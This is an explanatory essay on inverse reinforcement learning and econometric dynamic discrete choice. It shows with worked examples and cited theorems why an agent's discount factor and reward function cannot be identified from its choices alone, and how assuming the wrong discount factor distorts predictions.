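# Inferring an agent's discount factor and reward function from its behaviour

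## Rewards, discounting and inference from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a machine. Its goals are represented by a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, or to each action in a situation, according to how good it is for the agent at that moment. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a programmer supplies the reward and a computer learns by trial and error how to collect as much of it as it can. IRL is the inverse because it starts with the behaviour and infers the reward. Economists have studied the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. It is "dynamic" because today's choice affects tomorrow's options, and "discrete" because the agent picks from a list.

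The behaviour of an agent that plans ahead depends on both what it likes and how much it cares about the future. Researchers usually represent how much it cares about the future with a single number, the discount factor, and choose its value before looking at any data. The choice matters because impatience and indifference can produce the same behaviour. Someone who passes up a large payoff next year may be unwilling to wait for it, or may not want it very much.

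### The decision problem

Both fields describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the two literatures, define it by a set of states s, a set of actions a, and three further objects:

- transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
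- a reward function r(s, a), the immediate payoff, which economists call utility;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s.

The discount factor enters by multiplication. The agent counts a reward one period away at γ times its face value, a reward two periods away at γ² times, and so on, a pattern known as exponential discounting. The value of a state is the expected sum of everything that follows from it:

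V(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

Q(s, a) is the same sum when the agent takes action a first. As long as γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the sum is finite even if the process never ends.

Take a forester who can sell a stand of timber today for a payoff of 4, or sign a contract to deliver it in two years for a payoff of 5. Once she has signed she has no further choices to make. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, selling is worth 4 and signing is worth

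0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.9² × 5 = 4.05.

With a discount factor of 0.8, signing is worth only 0.64 × 5 = 3.2. The two options have equal value at a discount factor of about 0.894.

### The perfect optimiser and the softmax agent

To get from behaviour back to rewards, a researcher needs a rule that links them. The simplest is that the agent always takes the action with the highest Q. Its values then satisfy Bellman's equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

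Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′), with V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a).

The Bellman equation breaks an endless planning problem into single steps by setting the value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. A forester who optimises perfectly always signs if her discount factor γ is 0.9 and always sells if it is 0.8.

Real data do not look like that. Different people in what seems to be the same state make different choices, and a model of perfect optimisation gives some of those choices a probability of zero. One stray observation is then enough to refute every candidate reward function. Most of the work on inferring γ therefore uses a softmax agent, which picks better actions more often but not always:

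π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σₐ′ exp Q(s, a′).

Here Q is in units of the noise in the agent's choices. The softmax agent behaves almost like the perfect optimiser when the differences in reward are large relative to the noise, and chooses nearly at random when they are tiny. If the forester's payoffs of 4 and 5 are in these units, she signs 51 per cent of the time with γ at 0.9 and 31 per cent of the time with γ at 0.8. The logarithm of the ratio between the two choice probabilities equals the difference between the two Q values, so we can infer from her choice frequencies how much better one option is, as well as which is better.

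A softmax agent also has to plan around its own future noise. The first line of Bellman's equation stays as it was, but a smoother function replaces the maximum, and the result is the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′), with V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a).

The soft value of a state with several actions is always higher than the Q of its best action. For the forester with γ at 0.9, it is log(e⁴ + e⁴·⁰⁵), or about 4.72, while the better of her two options has a Q of 4.05. The extra 0.67 is the value of being able to choose, if the noise reflects something real that she responds to (some days selling suits her better, for reasons nobody else can see). A future state with many options therefore has a positive value for a softmax agent even if every reward in it is zero, and γ discounts that value too.

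### The inverse problem

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem in the form that machine learning took up: given an MDP without its reward function, and given optimal behaviour, find the reward function that the behaviour optimises. They treated the case in which the researcher knows the expert's whole policy, and the more realistic one in which the researcher has only a finite number of recorded trajectories. ("Expert" is the usual word for the agent under observation, skilled or not.)

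For a perfect optimiser with a known policy, the condition on the reward is short. Suppose that rewards depend on the state alone. Write r for the list of rewards, Pₑ for the table of transition probabilities under the expert's policy, and Pₐ for the table under some other action a. The values under the expert's policy are V = (I − γPₑ)⁻¹ r, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if no other action leads, on average, to better states, which means that for every a

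(Pₑ − Pₐ)(I − γPₑ)⁻¹ r ≥ 0.

The researcher already knows the discount factor, so the only unknown in this inequality is r. Giwa and Lee (2021), in *Estimation of Discount Factor in a Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework*, point out that a reward of zero everywhere satisfies the inequality for any behaviour, since an agent that gains nothing from any action has no reason to avoid any. Ng and Russell knew that many reward functions would satisfy it. They called this degeneracy the key issue and addressed it with heuristics that favour rewards under which the expert's policy does better than the alternatives by a wide margin.

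Anyone who only wants to copy the expert can learn the policy directly, by recording which actions go with which states. The reason to infer the reward function is that a policy fits one set of conditions. Suppose storms become more common, so that the timber has a 10 per cent chance of being worthless by the delivery date. For the perfectly optimising forester with γ at 0.9, the value of signing falls from 4.05 to about 3.65, so she sells. An observer who knew her reward function and discount factor would predict this choice, while one who had recorded only that she always signs would still expect her to sign.

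Sometimes the reward itself is of interest. Ng and Russell hoped to find out what natural systems optimise, and lecture notes from McGill University (2024) give bee foraging and birdsong as examples. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), who introduced a Bayesian version of IRL, mention eliciting people's preferences. In engineering, the reward is used to train a machine. A driver trades off speed, safety, comfort and much else. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) observe that these trade-offs are hard to write down as an explicit formula, but a competent driver can demonstrate them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a motive from AI safety, which is that a robot meant to serve a person's interests has to learn what the person values if it does not know at the outset.

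### Two fields, one set of equations

Econometricians derived the softmax agent by assuming that the agent has information the researcher lacks. In the 1970s Daniel McFadden modelled one-off choices by adding to each option's visible payoff a random component that only the chooser sees. John Rust extended the idea to sequences of choices in 1987. In Rust's model the agent optimises perfectly. It sees a new random shock for each action in each period and takes the action with the highest sum of Q and the shock. The choices look random to the researcher, who cannot see the shocks. If the shocks are independent draws from the type 1 extreme value distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choice probabilities follow exactly the softmax rule, which economists call the multinomial logit, and the values satisfy the soft Bellman equation.

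In machine learning, Brian Ziebart and colleagues (2010) described an expert by the discounted totals of certain measurable features along its path, such as the kinds of road a driver uses. Many policies reproduce those totals, so they chose the most random one, to avoid assuming anything the data do not require. They measured randomness by causal entropy. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this is the uncertainty of each action given only what the agent knows when it acts. It excludes randomness in the environment, which the agent cannot control. The solution is a softmax policy that obeys the soft Bellman equation, and the feature weights in the reward function are the Lagrange multipliers that enforce the match with the expert's totals.

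Rawat and Rust conclude that the two constructions are mathematically equivalent under the extreme value assumption, although they were developed independently in literatures that began more than a decade apart. The fields still disagree about what the randomness is. Econometricians treat it as a part of the reward that only the agent can observe. In the machine learning version, the agent acts as if it earned a bonus for varying its behaviour, which Rawat and Rust find hard to justify for humans. Ramachandran and Amir's method differs from both. It applies the softmax rule to the Q values of a perfect optimiser, so the randomness amounts to error that the agent does not foresee when it plans.

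The two fields differ more in why they want the answer. Econometricians mostly want to predict the effects of policies that no government has tried. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars at some of the highest rates in the world, and the rates have varied too little for past data to show what a cut would do. In a 2022 study described by Rawat and Rust, Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then computed how they would behave under other taxes. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. Machine learning researchers mostly want a system that acts well. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, using a reward function with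 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

### The discount factor as an assumption

Researchers in both inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and econometrics usually fix the discount factor in advance. Giwa and Lee report that reinforcement learning researchers usually set γ at 0.9 or more, and that most IRL researchers treat it as known or pick a value arbitrarily. In econometrics, *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) gives 0.95 as a typical choice. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2025) gives a range of 0.9 to 0.99 for most applied studies.

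Small differences within that range have large effects on value. A reward of 1 in every period for ever is worth 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at a factor of 0.9, 20 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. The length of a period matters too. A factor of 0.95 per year is about 0.999 per week, whereas a factor of 0.90 per week shrinks a payment one year away to less than half a per cent of its face value. *Determining Consumers Discount Rates with Field Studies* estimated a weekly factor of 0.90 for mobile phone customers who moved to a new kind of tariff. Hao and colleagues list several other studies whose estimates fall below the conventional range. Each estimate rests on its own assumptions, so they do not show how far wrong the convention is, but they make it hard to treat 0.95 as a safe default.

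The two fields fix γ for different reasons. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the programmer may set γ at will because it is part of the task being designed, but in the inverse problem γ is a fact about the expert, and the programmer's chosen value may be wrong. Econometricians fix γ because it cannot be identified from choices without further restrictions, as Rust showed in 1994 and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002.

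### What it means to identify a quantity

Econometricians distinguish uncertainty that more data would remove from uncertainty that would remain even with unlimited data. The study of identification concerns the second kind. Researchers assume that they know the expert's policy and the transition probabilities exactly, then work out what they still cannot infer.

Two pairs of reward function and discount factor are observationally equivalent if they produce the same behaviour. The identified set of a quantity is the set of values that fit unlimited data under the stated assumptions. If the set has only one member, the quantity is point identified.

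The forester's choice illustrates both set and point identification when the researcher knows that the payoffs are 4 and 5. If she is a perfect optimiser and always signs, any γ above 0.894 is consistent with her choice, so the identified set runs from 0.894 to 1. If she is a softmax agent and signs 51.25 per cent of the time, the log ratio of her choice probabilities is 0.05. Only a γ of 0.9 produces that ratio, so γ is point identified.

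That result depends entirely on the assumption about the payoffs. An assumption shrinks the identified set whether or not it is true, and a false one can shrink it to a single wrong value. Suppose the researcher knows the payoff of 4 but not what the later payment is worth to the forester. A later payoff of 5 with γ at 0.9 gives signing a value of 4.05, and so does a payoff of 16.2 with γ at 0.5. A patient forester and an impatient one who values the later payment much more would therefore sign equally often, and more observations of the same choice would not tell them apart.

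## Why one agent's behaviour fits every discount factor

A simpler choice than the forester's shows exactly which combinations of reward and discount factor produce the same behaviour. An agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait one period for a larger reward L, with no further choices afterwards. A researcher watches many separate repetitions and finds that the agent waits 73.1 per cent of the time.

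For a softmax agent, taking the small reward has a Q of 1. Waiting pays nothing now and L one period later, so it has a Q of γL. The log ratio of the two choice probabilities, log(0.731 / 0.269), is 1, and it equals the difference between the two Qs:

γL − 1 = 1, so γL = 2.

How often the agent waits gives one equation, γL = 2, with two unknowns, the discount factor γ and the value L of the later reward. An agent with γ = 0.5 and L = 4 waits as often as one with γ = 0.8 and L = 2.5. Every discount factor above 0 fits the behaviour if L is 2/γ.

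A discount factor of exactly 0 does not fit yet. An agent that ignores the future would compare 1 with nothing, and would wait only 26.9 per cent of the time. But this depends on the assumption that waiting is worth nothing in itself. The agent might enjoy the anticipation, or dislike the inconvenience. If waiting has an immediate reward w, the condition becomes w + γL = 2, and many more combinations fit:

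| Discount factor γ | Reward for waiting itself, w | Later reward, L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | any amount |
| 0.1 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −7 | 10 |

All six agents wait 73.1 per cent of the time, but for different reasons. The first values only immediate reward and likes waiting, while the last is patient and puts up with waiting, which it hates, to get a large reward later.

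### The general result

The same thing happens in any Markov decision process, however many states and actions it has. Suppose that a researcher knows the transition probabilities and the agent's policy π exactly, and that the policy gives every action some positive probability. Pick any γ from 0 up to but not including 1. Pick any function V that assigns a number to each state. Now define the reward as

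r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

A softmax agent with this reward and discount factor follows the policy π, and V is its value function. This is Theorem 1 of *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021), with rewards measured in units of the noise.

Most of the proof is substitution. Suppose for the moment that V really is the agent's value function. Then Q(s, a) is r(s, a) plus the discounted expected value of the next state. The reward contains the same discounted term with a minus sign, so the two cancel:

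Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s).

Taking exponentials gives exp Q(s, a) = π(a | s) exp V(s). The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the sum of exp Q(s, a) over all actions is exp V(s). The logarithm of that sum is V(s), as the soft Bellman equation requires. Dividing exp Q(s, a) by the sum gives π(a | s), the policy we started from.

It remains to check that no other value function solves the same equation and leads to different behaviour. Suppose W is another solution, and write g for the difference W − V. Putting W into the soft Bellman equation gives

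exp g(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) exp( γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) g(s′) ).

Let M be the largest value of g in any state. The right-hand side is a weighted average of terms that are at most exp(γM), so in the state where g equals M, exp(M) ≤ exp(γM), and therefore M ≤ γM. Since γ is below 1, M cannot be positive. The same argument shows that the smallest value of g cannot be negative. So g is zero everywhere, and W and V are the same function.

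The formula also covers every reward function that fits the agent's behaviour. A softmax agent's policy satisfies log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), whatever its reward. Writing out Q and solving for the reward gives the same formula, with the agent's own value function as V.

In the waiting example, waiting leads to a state with value L, and the starting state has value log(e¹ + e²), or about 2.313. The formula then gives a reward of −1.313 + 2.313 = 1 for taking the small reward and −0.313 + 2.313 − γL = 2 − γL for waiting, which is the condition used in the table.

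The simplest choice is γ = 0 and V = 0, which makes the reward log π(a | s). This agent doesn't plan, and its immediate rewards alone explain how often it chooses each action. Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator, and it fits any observed policy perfectly. The same reward fits at every discount factor, because the term containing γ disappears when V is zero. An agent with this reward and γ = 0.99 does look ahead, but every state it could reach has the same value, so looking ahead doesn't change its choices.

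### Two kinds of freedom

Cao and colleagues count the unknowns in a problem with n states and k actions. The reward function consists of n × k numbers, but the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state, and these are the values of V. A problem with 100 states and 4 actions has 400 unknown rewards and 300 independent numbers from the policy, so 100 numbers remain free if the researcher knows γ, and 101 if γ is also unknown.

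The freedom in V and the freedom in γ have different causes, and removing one does not remove the other.

If γ stays fixed and V changes by h(s) in each state, the reward changes by h(s) − γ E[h(s′)], where E[h(s′)] is the expected value of h in the next state. This moves reward between the present and the future without changing how any two actions in the same state compare. Machine learning researchers call this potential-based reward shaping. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that a change of this form leaves the optimal policy of a perfect optimiser the same in every environment. Cao and colleagues' theorem adds the converse, that if two reward functions give a softmax agent the same policy in one fixed environment at a given γ, they differ by a change of this form.

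If γ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while V stays fixed, the agent gives more weight to the states its actions lead to. Actions that lead to good states would then become more attractive. To keep the behaviour the same, the immediate reward of each action has to fall by 0.3 × E[V(s′)], which exactly offsets the added weight.

Cao and colleagues focus mainly on the freedom in V and treat γ as known. But their theorem holds for every γ below 1, so the policy alone cannot rule out any value of γ.

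### What happens when a reference action is fixed

Econometricians usually deal with the freedom in V by choosing a reference action and setting its reward to a known number in every state, often zero. Write a₀ for the reference action. With its reward at zero, the formula becomes

V(s) = −log π(a₀ | s) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a₀) V(s′).

This is one linear equation for each state, and the equations have exactly one solution for V. Once V is known, the formula gives the rewards of all the other actions. So for each γ there is now a single reward function that fits, and it changes with γ.

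For example, a firm might run one delivery van, which is either new or old. Each period the firm either keeps its van, which leaves it with an old van next period, or replaces it, which leaves it with a new one. The firm keeps a new van 90 per cent of the time and an old one 50 per cent of the time. We set the reward for replacing to zero in both states.

Replacing leads to the same future whether the current van is new or old. The difference in value between the two states therefore depends only on how often the firm replaces in each, and it comes to log(0.5 / 0.1), or about 1.61. A firm that keeps its van gives up the chance to start next period with a new one, which costs it 1.61γ. The immediate reward for keeping has to make up for that cost as well as account for the observed frequencies:

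- r(keep, new) = 2.20 + 1.61γ
- r(keep, old) = 0 + 1.61γ

The first terms are the log ratios of keeping to replacing, log(0.9 / 0.1) and log(0.5 / 0.5).

If γ is 0, keeping and replacing an old van are equally good. If γ is 0.9, keeping an old van is worth 1.45 more today than replacing it, but the firm still replaces it half the time because it wants a new van next period. The short-sighted firm and the far-sighted firm produce the same data on keeping and replacing.

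The researcher can infer from the firm's choices that, with a new van, the Q of keeping exceeds the Q of replacing by 2.20 under every discount factor. But the researcher can't tell from those choices how much of the 2.20 comes from the immediate reward and how much from the future.

### Where the result comes from

Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, proved a version of this for econometric models. In their two-period setup, the agent makes a choice in the first period, subject to the usual random shocks, and the value of the second period depends on the state it reaches. The unknowns are the first-period rewards, the second-period values, the discount factor and the probability distribution of the shocks.

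Their Proposition 2 has two parts. First, if a researcher fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and both the current reward and the future value of the reference action, then exactly one set of rewards for the other actions fits the data. Second, another researcher who fixes those quantities at different values can also find rewards that fit the data perfectly, so no amount of evidence about choices can show which researcher is right.

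Economists already knew that these models were not identified. Magnac and Thesmar wanted to measure how far from identified they were, and found that the missing information consists of the discount factor, the shock distribution and the reference action's payoffs. More would be missing if the discount factor or the shocks could vary with the agent's situation, or if some unobserved tastes persisted from one period to the next.

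The idea is older than their paper. Abbring and Daljord trace the result about discount factors to Lemma 3.3 in John Rust's handbook chapter, *Structural estimation of Markov decision processes* (1994), and to Proposition 2. Magnac and Thesmar say that Rust's proof does not apply to their model because the proof assumes no unobserved shocks. They also credit Charles Manski, who proved in 1993 that every dynamic model of this kind is observationally equivalent to a static one with a discount factor of zero. Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) also credit Manski with the point that choices alone cannot identify the discount factor together with an unrestricted payoff function.

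Cao and colleagues' theorem comes from machine learning. It covers agents with no final period, and its formula gives every reward function that fits the agent's behaviour, because the value function in it can be chosen freely. Abbring and Daljord state the corresponding econometric result for an infinite horizon. When the reference action's reward is set to zero, each discount factor from 0 up to 1 has one set of rewards that fits.

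### A perfect fit is not evidence of planning

The theorem starts from an arbitrary policy, and the proof doesn't require the policy to come from an agent that plans or has goals. Suppose the van firm's manager makes each period's decision by tossing a coin. For each γ, the formula still gives a reward function under which a far-sighted softmax agent would choose each action with the same probabilities as the coin toss.

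Abbring and Daljord conclude that data on choices and states cannot refute the model unless the researcher restricts the rewards. If a researcher sets γ to 0.95 and leaves the rewards unrestricted, a perfect fit is no evidence that 0.95 is right, because the model would fit just as well with γ at 0 or 0.5. Comparing the fit of several discount factors is informative only if the reward function is too restricted to adjust to each of them, and the result then depends on which restrictions the researcher chose.

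Cao and colleagues also use the theorem to criticise existing IRL methods. In one common form of maximum entropy IRL, the probability of a whole path is proportional to the exponential of the total reward along it. They read this as assuming that the probability of each action is proportional to exp r(s, a), which is how a softmax agent behaves if all states have the same value. On this reading, many IRL methods implicitly treat the expert as myopic.

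I would not extend the criticism to every method with "maximum entropy" in its name.

This interpretation is exact when the exponentiated rewards have the same sum in every state. Otherwise, assigning probabilities to whole paths makes an early action more likely if it leads to larger rewards later, which is a form of planning. In the causal entropy version, the expert plans explicitly.

### Perfect optimisers

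An agent that always picks the best action reveals even less. Suppose the researcher knows which action it chooses in each state. Give that action a reward of 1 and all the others a reward of 0. The agent then earns 1 in every period by behaving as observed, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), which is the most any policy can earn. Deviating today lowers this total by at least 1, whatever γ is, because the agent earns 0 today instead of 1 and can earn at most 1 in each later period. The observed behaviour is therefore the only optimal behaviour at every discount factor from 0 up to, but not including, 1.

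Cao and colleagues mention a looser form of this construction, in which the chosen action has any positive reward and the others have none. This works for a myopic agent, but for an agent that plans ahead, the positive reward has to be the same in every state, or at least not vary too much. If the chosen action had a reward of 1 in one state and 100 in another, a patient agent might give up the 1 to reach the state where it can get 100.

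In the waiting example, a perfect optimiser that always waits reveals only the inequality γL ≥ 1, just as the forester who always signs reveals only an inequality. The softmax agent's occasional impatience narrows the possibilities to the curve γL = 2, but every positive discount factor still fits with some value of L.

### What the result assumes

The theorem depends on several premises, and some of them matter more than others for anyone who wants to infer γ.

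The most important assumption is that the reward function is unrestricted. Each action in each state may have any reward, so a change in the rewards can offset a change in γ. A researcher who knows the rewards from another source can infer γ, as in the forester's case. Partial knowledge of the rewards can also help, such as knowing that they depend only on the state.

The theorem also assumes that the noise is known, and dropping this assumption makes the discount factor harder to infer. If the shocks are σ times as large as the researcher thinks, the condition in the waiting example becomes γL = 1 + σ. Even if the researcher knows that L is 4, γ is 0.375 if σ is 0.5, and 0.75 if σ is 2. Abbring and Daljord describe a more general result by Andriy Norets and Xun Tang, that every discount factor between 0 and 1 remains possible if the researcher assumes only that the shocks are continuously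 distributed and satisfy the usual independence condition.

The researcher also has to know what the agent expects to happen. Magnac and Thesmar assume that the agent knows the true transition probabilities, which they call quite a strong assumption. An agent that doubts whether the later reward will arrive behaves like one that discounts it more heavily.

The data come from one agent in one environment, a limitation that researchers can sometimes get round. Cao and colleagues show that data from two agents with the same reward but different known discount factors, or from one agent in two sufficiently different environments, can be enough to recover the reward up to a constant.

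Finally, the agent discounts exponentially, and its reward function and discount factor stay the same over time. If rewards may change from period to period, a deadline does not remove the problem. Cao and colleagues derive the same formula for that case, with a separate value function for each period. Allowing other patterns of discounting, such as present bias, adds more unknowns.

Collecting more data of the same kind does not help, because the theorem already assumes that the researcher knows the policy exactly. A softmax agent eventually tries every action, so if it can get from any state to any other, one long enough record of its behaviour reveals the whole policy. With 100 repetitions of the waiting choice, a 95 per cent confidence interval for γL runs from about 1.56 to 2.44, and with 10,000 it narrows to about 1.96 to 2.04. The extra observations give a more precise estimate of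 the product, but γ = 0.1 with L = 20 still fits them exactly as well as γ = 0.8 with L = 2.5.

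## What follows from assuming the wrong discount factor

If an agent waits 73.1 per cent of the time, its behaviour is consistent with every positive discount factor. A researcher who assumes the wrong γ can therefore still reproduce that choice, but the mistake causes errors when they use the inferred reward to predict a different one.

Suppose the agent's true γ is 0.5 and the later reward L is worth 4. A researcher who assumes a γ of 0.9 infers that L is 2/0.9, or 2.22. If the delay then grows from one period to two, the later reward is worth 0.5² × 4 = 1 to the agent, the same as the small reward, so the agent waits half the time. The researcher calculates 0.9² × 2.22 = 1.8 and predicts that the agent will wait 69 per cent of the time.

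| Delay in periods | Agent waits | Researcher predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 77% |
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 50% | 69% |
| 3 | 38% | 65% |
| 5 | 29% | 58% |

The prediction is exact at the delay in the data, too low at a shorter delay and too high at longer ones. Each extra period multiplies the researcher's overestimate of the later reward by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. (The gap between the percentages closes again at very long delays, because both approach the 27 per cent of an agent for whom waiting is worth nothing.)

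If the small reward rises from 1 to 2, the researcher still correctly predicts that the agent will wait 50 per cent of the time, because the change affects only the present. If the later reward instead gains a bonus of 1, the researcher predicts that the agent will wait 87 per cent of the time, but it waits only 82 per cent of the time.

### Which predictions survive

The general formula for rewards that fit a softmax agent's policy π leaves both the discount factor γ and the value function V free. Some predictions do not depend on V, and a few do not depend on γ either.

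Take a change that adds a known amount Δ(s, a) to the reward, such as a subsidy, and leaves the transition probabilities alone. Write g(s) for the resulting rise in the value of state s. Substituting the formula for the reward into the soft Bellman equation gives

g(s) = log Σₐ π(a | s) exp( Δ(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) g(s′) ),

and the new probability of action a is

π(a | s) exp( Δ(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) g(s′) − g(s) ).

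V no longer appears, so for a given γ, the old policy and the size of the subsidy are enough to predict the new policy. The researcher's choice of reference action doesn't affect the prediction. If the subsidy lasts only one period, g is zero from the next period on, and γ no longer appears either.

The firm with one van replaces an old van half the time. Suppose a government pays it a subsidy of 1, in units of the noise, for replacing. If the subsidy lasts one period, the firm replaces an old van 73 per cent of the time, whatever its γ. If the subsidy is permanent, the firm still does so 73 per cent of the time if γ = 0, but only 67 per cent if γ = 0.9. The far-sighted firm has less reason to replace the van now because it can collect the subsidy later.

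Predictions depend on V again when the transition probabilities change. Suppose vans become more durable, so that a new van the firm keeps has an even chance of still being new next period. A firm with γ = 0 ignores this and still replaces old vans half the time. With γ = 0.9 and the reward for replacing set to zero, the model predicts 64 per cent, because a new van is now a better investment. But the reward log π(a | s) also fits the original data at γ = 0.9, and with it the model predicts 50 per cent, so even the correct γ would not determine the prediction.

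Andriy Norets and Xun Tang (2014), in *Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models*, showed for choices between two actions that setting the reference action's reward to zero does not affect predicted behaviour when payoffs change by a known amount, but can change it when transition probabilities change. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, gave a general method for checking other changes, including proportional changes in payoffs and changes in the available actions. They take the discount factor as known, so a prediction that passes their check can still be wrong if the researcher has the wrong γ.

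### When the wrong discount factor spoils the fit

In the waiting example, the wrong discount factor still reproduces the data, but an algorithm that assumes the wrong one fails to do so in a five-state example by Giwa and Lee, who propose estimating γ together with the reward. An agent that starts in state S1 can reach a reward of 1 in S4 or a reward of 10 in S5. Its true γ is 0.35. Giwa and Lee passed its behaviour to a maximum entropy IRL algorithm that assumed a γ of 0.9, then computed the best policy for the reward the algorithm learnt.

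| | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −8 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Learnt reward | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.0 | −0.1 | 9.9 |
| Agent's action | a4 | a3 | a5 | none | none |
| Best action for learnt reward | a2 | a3 | a5 | none | none |

The algorithm came close to the true reward in S5 but missed the penalty in S2 completely. The new policy differs from the agent's in S1, where the agent chooses between the near reward and the far one.

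This evidence is weaker than it looks, because part of the error may come from the algorithm. The learnt reward does not reproduce the behaviour it was learnt from, although some reward would at γ = 0.9 if rewards could depend on the action. The algorithm assigns rewards to states alone and fits the probabilities of whole paths, while the comparison uses only the single best action.

Giwa and Lee also ran Ng and Russell's original linear programme on the same demonstrations with different discount factors, and the learnt reward varied significantly. Their second example, which has three states, shows a different difficulty, that the expert's discount factor affects which parts of the environment the researcher observes. An expert with γ = 0.92 never visits one of the states, and an expert with γ around 0.2 never visits another.

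### How large the error can be

A few examples cannot show how bad the errors might get. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) treats the problem generally by defining when an inference is robust to a false assumption.

Let f be the rule by which the researcher believes the agent turns a reward function into a policy, and let g be the rule the agent really follows. If the true reward is r, the researcher observes the policy g(r) and, given unlimited data, settles on some reward r̂ for which f(r̂) = g(r). The researcher's rule f is robust to g if r̂ is equivalent to r for every possible true reward. Three technical conditions complete the definition:

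- f and g are different rules;
- f can produce every policy that g can, so the data never look impossible to the researcher;
- f would lead to an equivalent reward if it were correct.

Skalse and Abate use "equivalent" in two senses. Two reward functions are equivalent in the weaker sense if they have the same optimal policies, and in the stronger sense if they rank all policies in the same order.

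By this standard, the usual models of noisy choice tolerate a wrong noise level. A researcher who assumes twice the true noise infers rewards twice as large, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. By contrast, Skalse and Abate prove that a model with a wrong discount factor fails even the weaker test if potential-based shaping at its own γ never changes the policy it predicts. Perfect optimisation, the softmax rule and causal entropy all have this property. The only exception is an environment where the agent's actions do not affect what happens next.

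The proof turns on a simple piece of algebra. Write γ for the agent's discount factor and γ̂ for the one the researcher assumes. Shaping at γ̂ adds γ̂Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ is any function of the state, and the researcher cannot detect it. But

γ̂Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ̂ − γ)Φ(s′).

The part in square brackets does not affect the behaviour of an agent with discount factor γ, but the remainder does, because it is a bonus for arriving in state s′. Φ can be as large as we like, so this bonus can outweigh every genuine reward even when γ̂ and γ are almost equal.

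In the waiting example, the agent again has γ = 0.5 and L = 4 and gets no immediate reward from waiting. The researcher assumes γ̂ = 0.51 and allows waiting to have an immediate reward w. Any w and L with w + 0.51L = 2 fit the data exactly, including w = −202 and L = 400. At the true γ, these rewards make waiting worth −202 + 200 = −2. An agent with γ = 0.5 and these rewards would wait only 5 per cent of the time, whereas the observed agent prefers to wait.

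In the 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate expected that the learnt reward would "presumably" be similar to the true one if the two discount factors were close. They revisited the question with a measure of distance between rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a distance called STARC, which they compute in three steps:

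1. For each reward function, collect all the versions that differ from it only by potential-based shaping, or by how the reward for an action is spread over the states it may lead to.
2. Pick the version with the smallest Euclidean length, and rescale it to length 1.
3. Take half the Euclidean distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 if they point in opposite directions. A model is ε-robust if the distance between the learnt and the true reward never exceeds ε. Skalse and Abate prove that when the assumed discount factor differs from the true one, however slightly, no standard model is ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. The theorem holds whether they compute the distance with the true γ, the assumed γ or some third value. A distance of 0.5 means that the two rescaled rewards are 60 degrees apart, compared with 90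 degrees for unrelated rewards.

This is a worst-case result. It shows that some pair of true and learnt rewards lies that far apart, but not how often a researcher would meet such a pair. In the waiting example, the reversal needed payoffs hundreds of times larger than the noise. A researcher who knew that L was between −10 and 10 could misjudge the value of waiting by at most 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, which is negligible. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the rewards may remove the bad cases, provided that the true reward satisfies the restriction. In an extreme example from their 2022 paper, only one transition carries any reward. A wrong γ is then harmless, because the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal.

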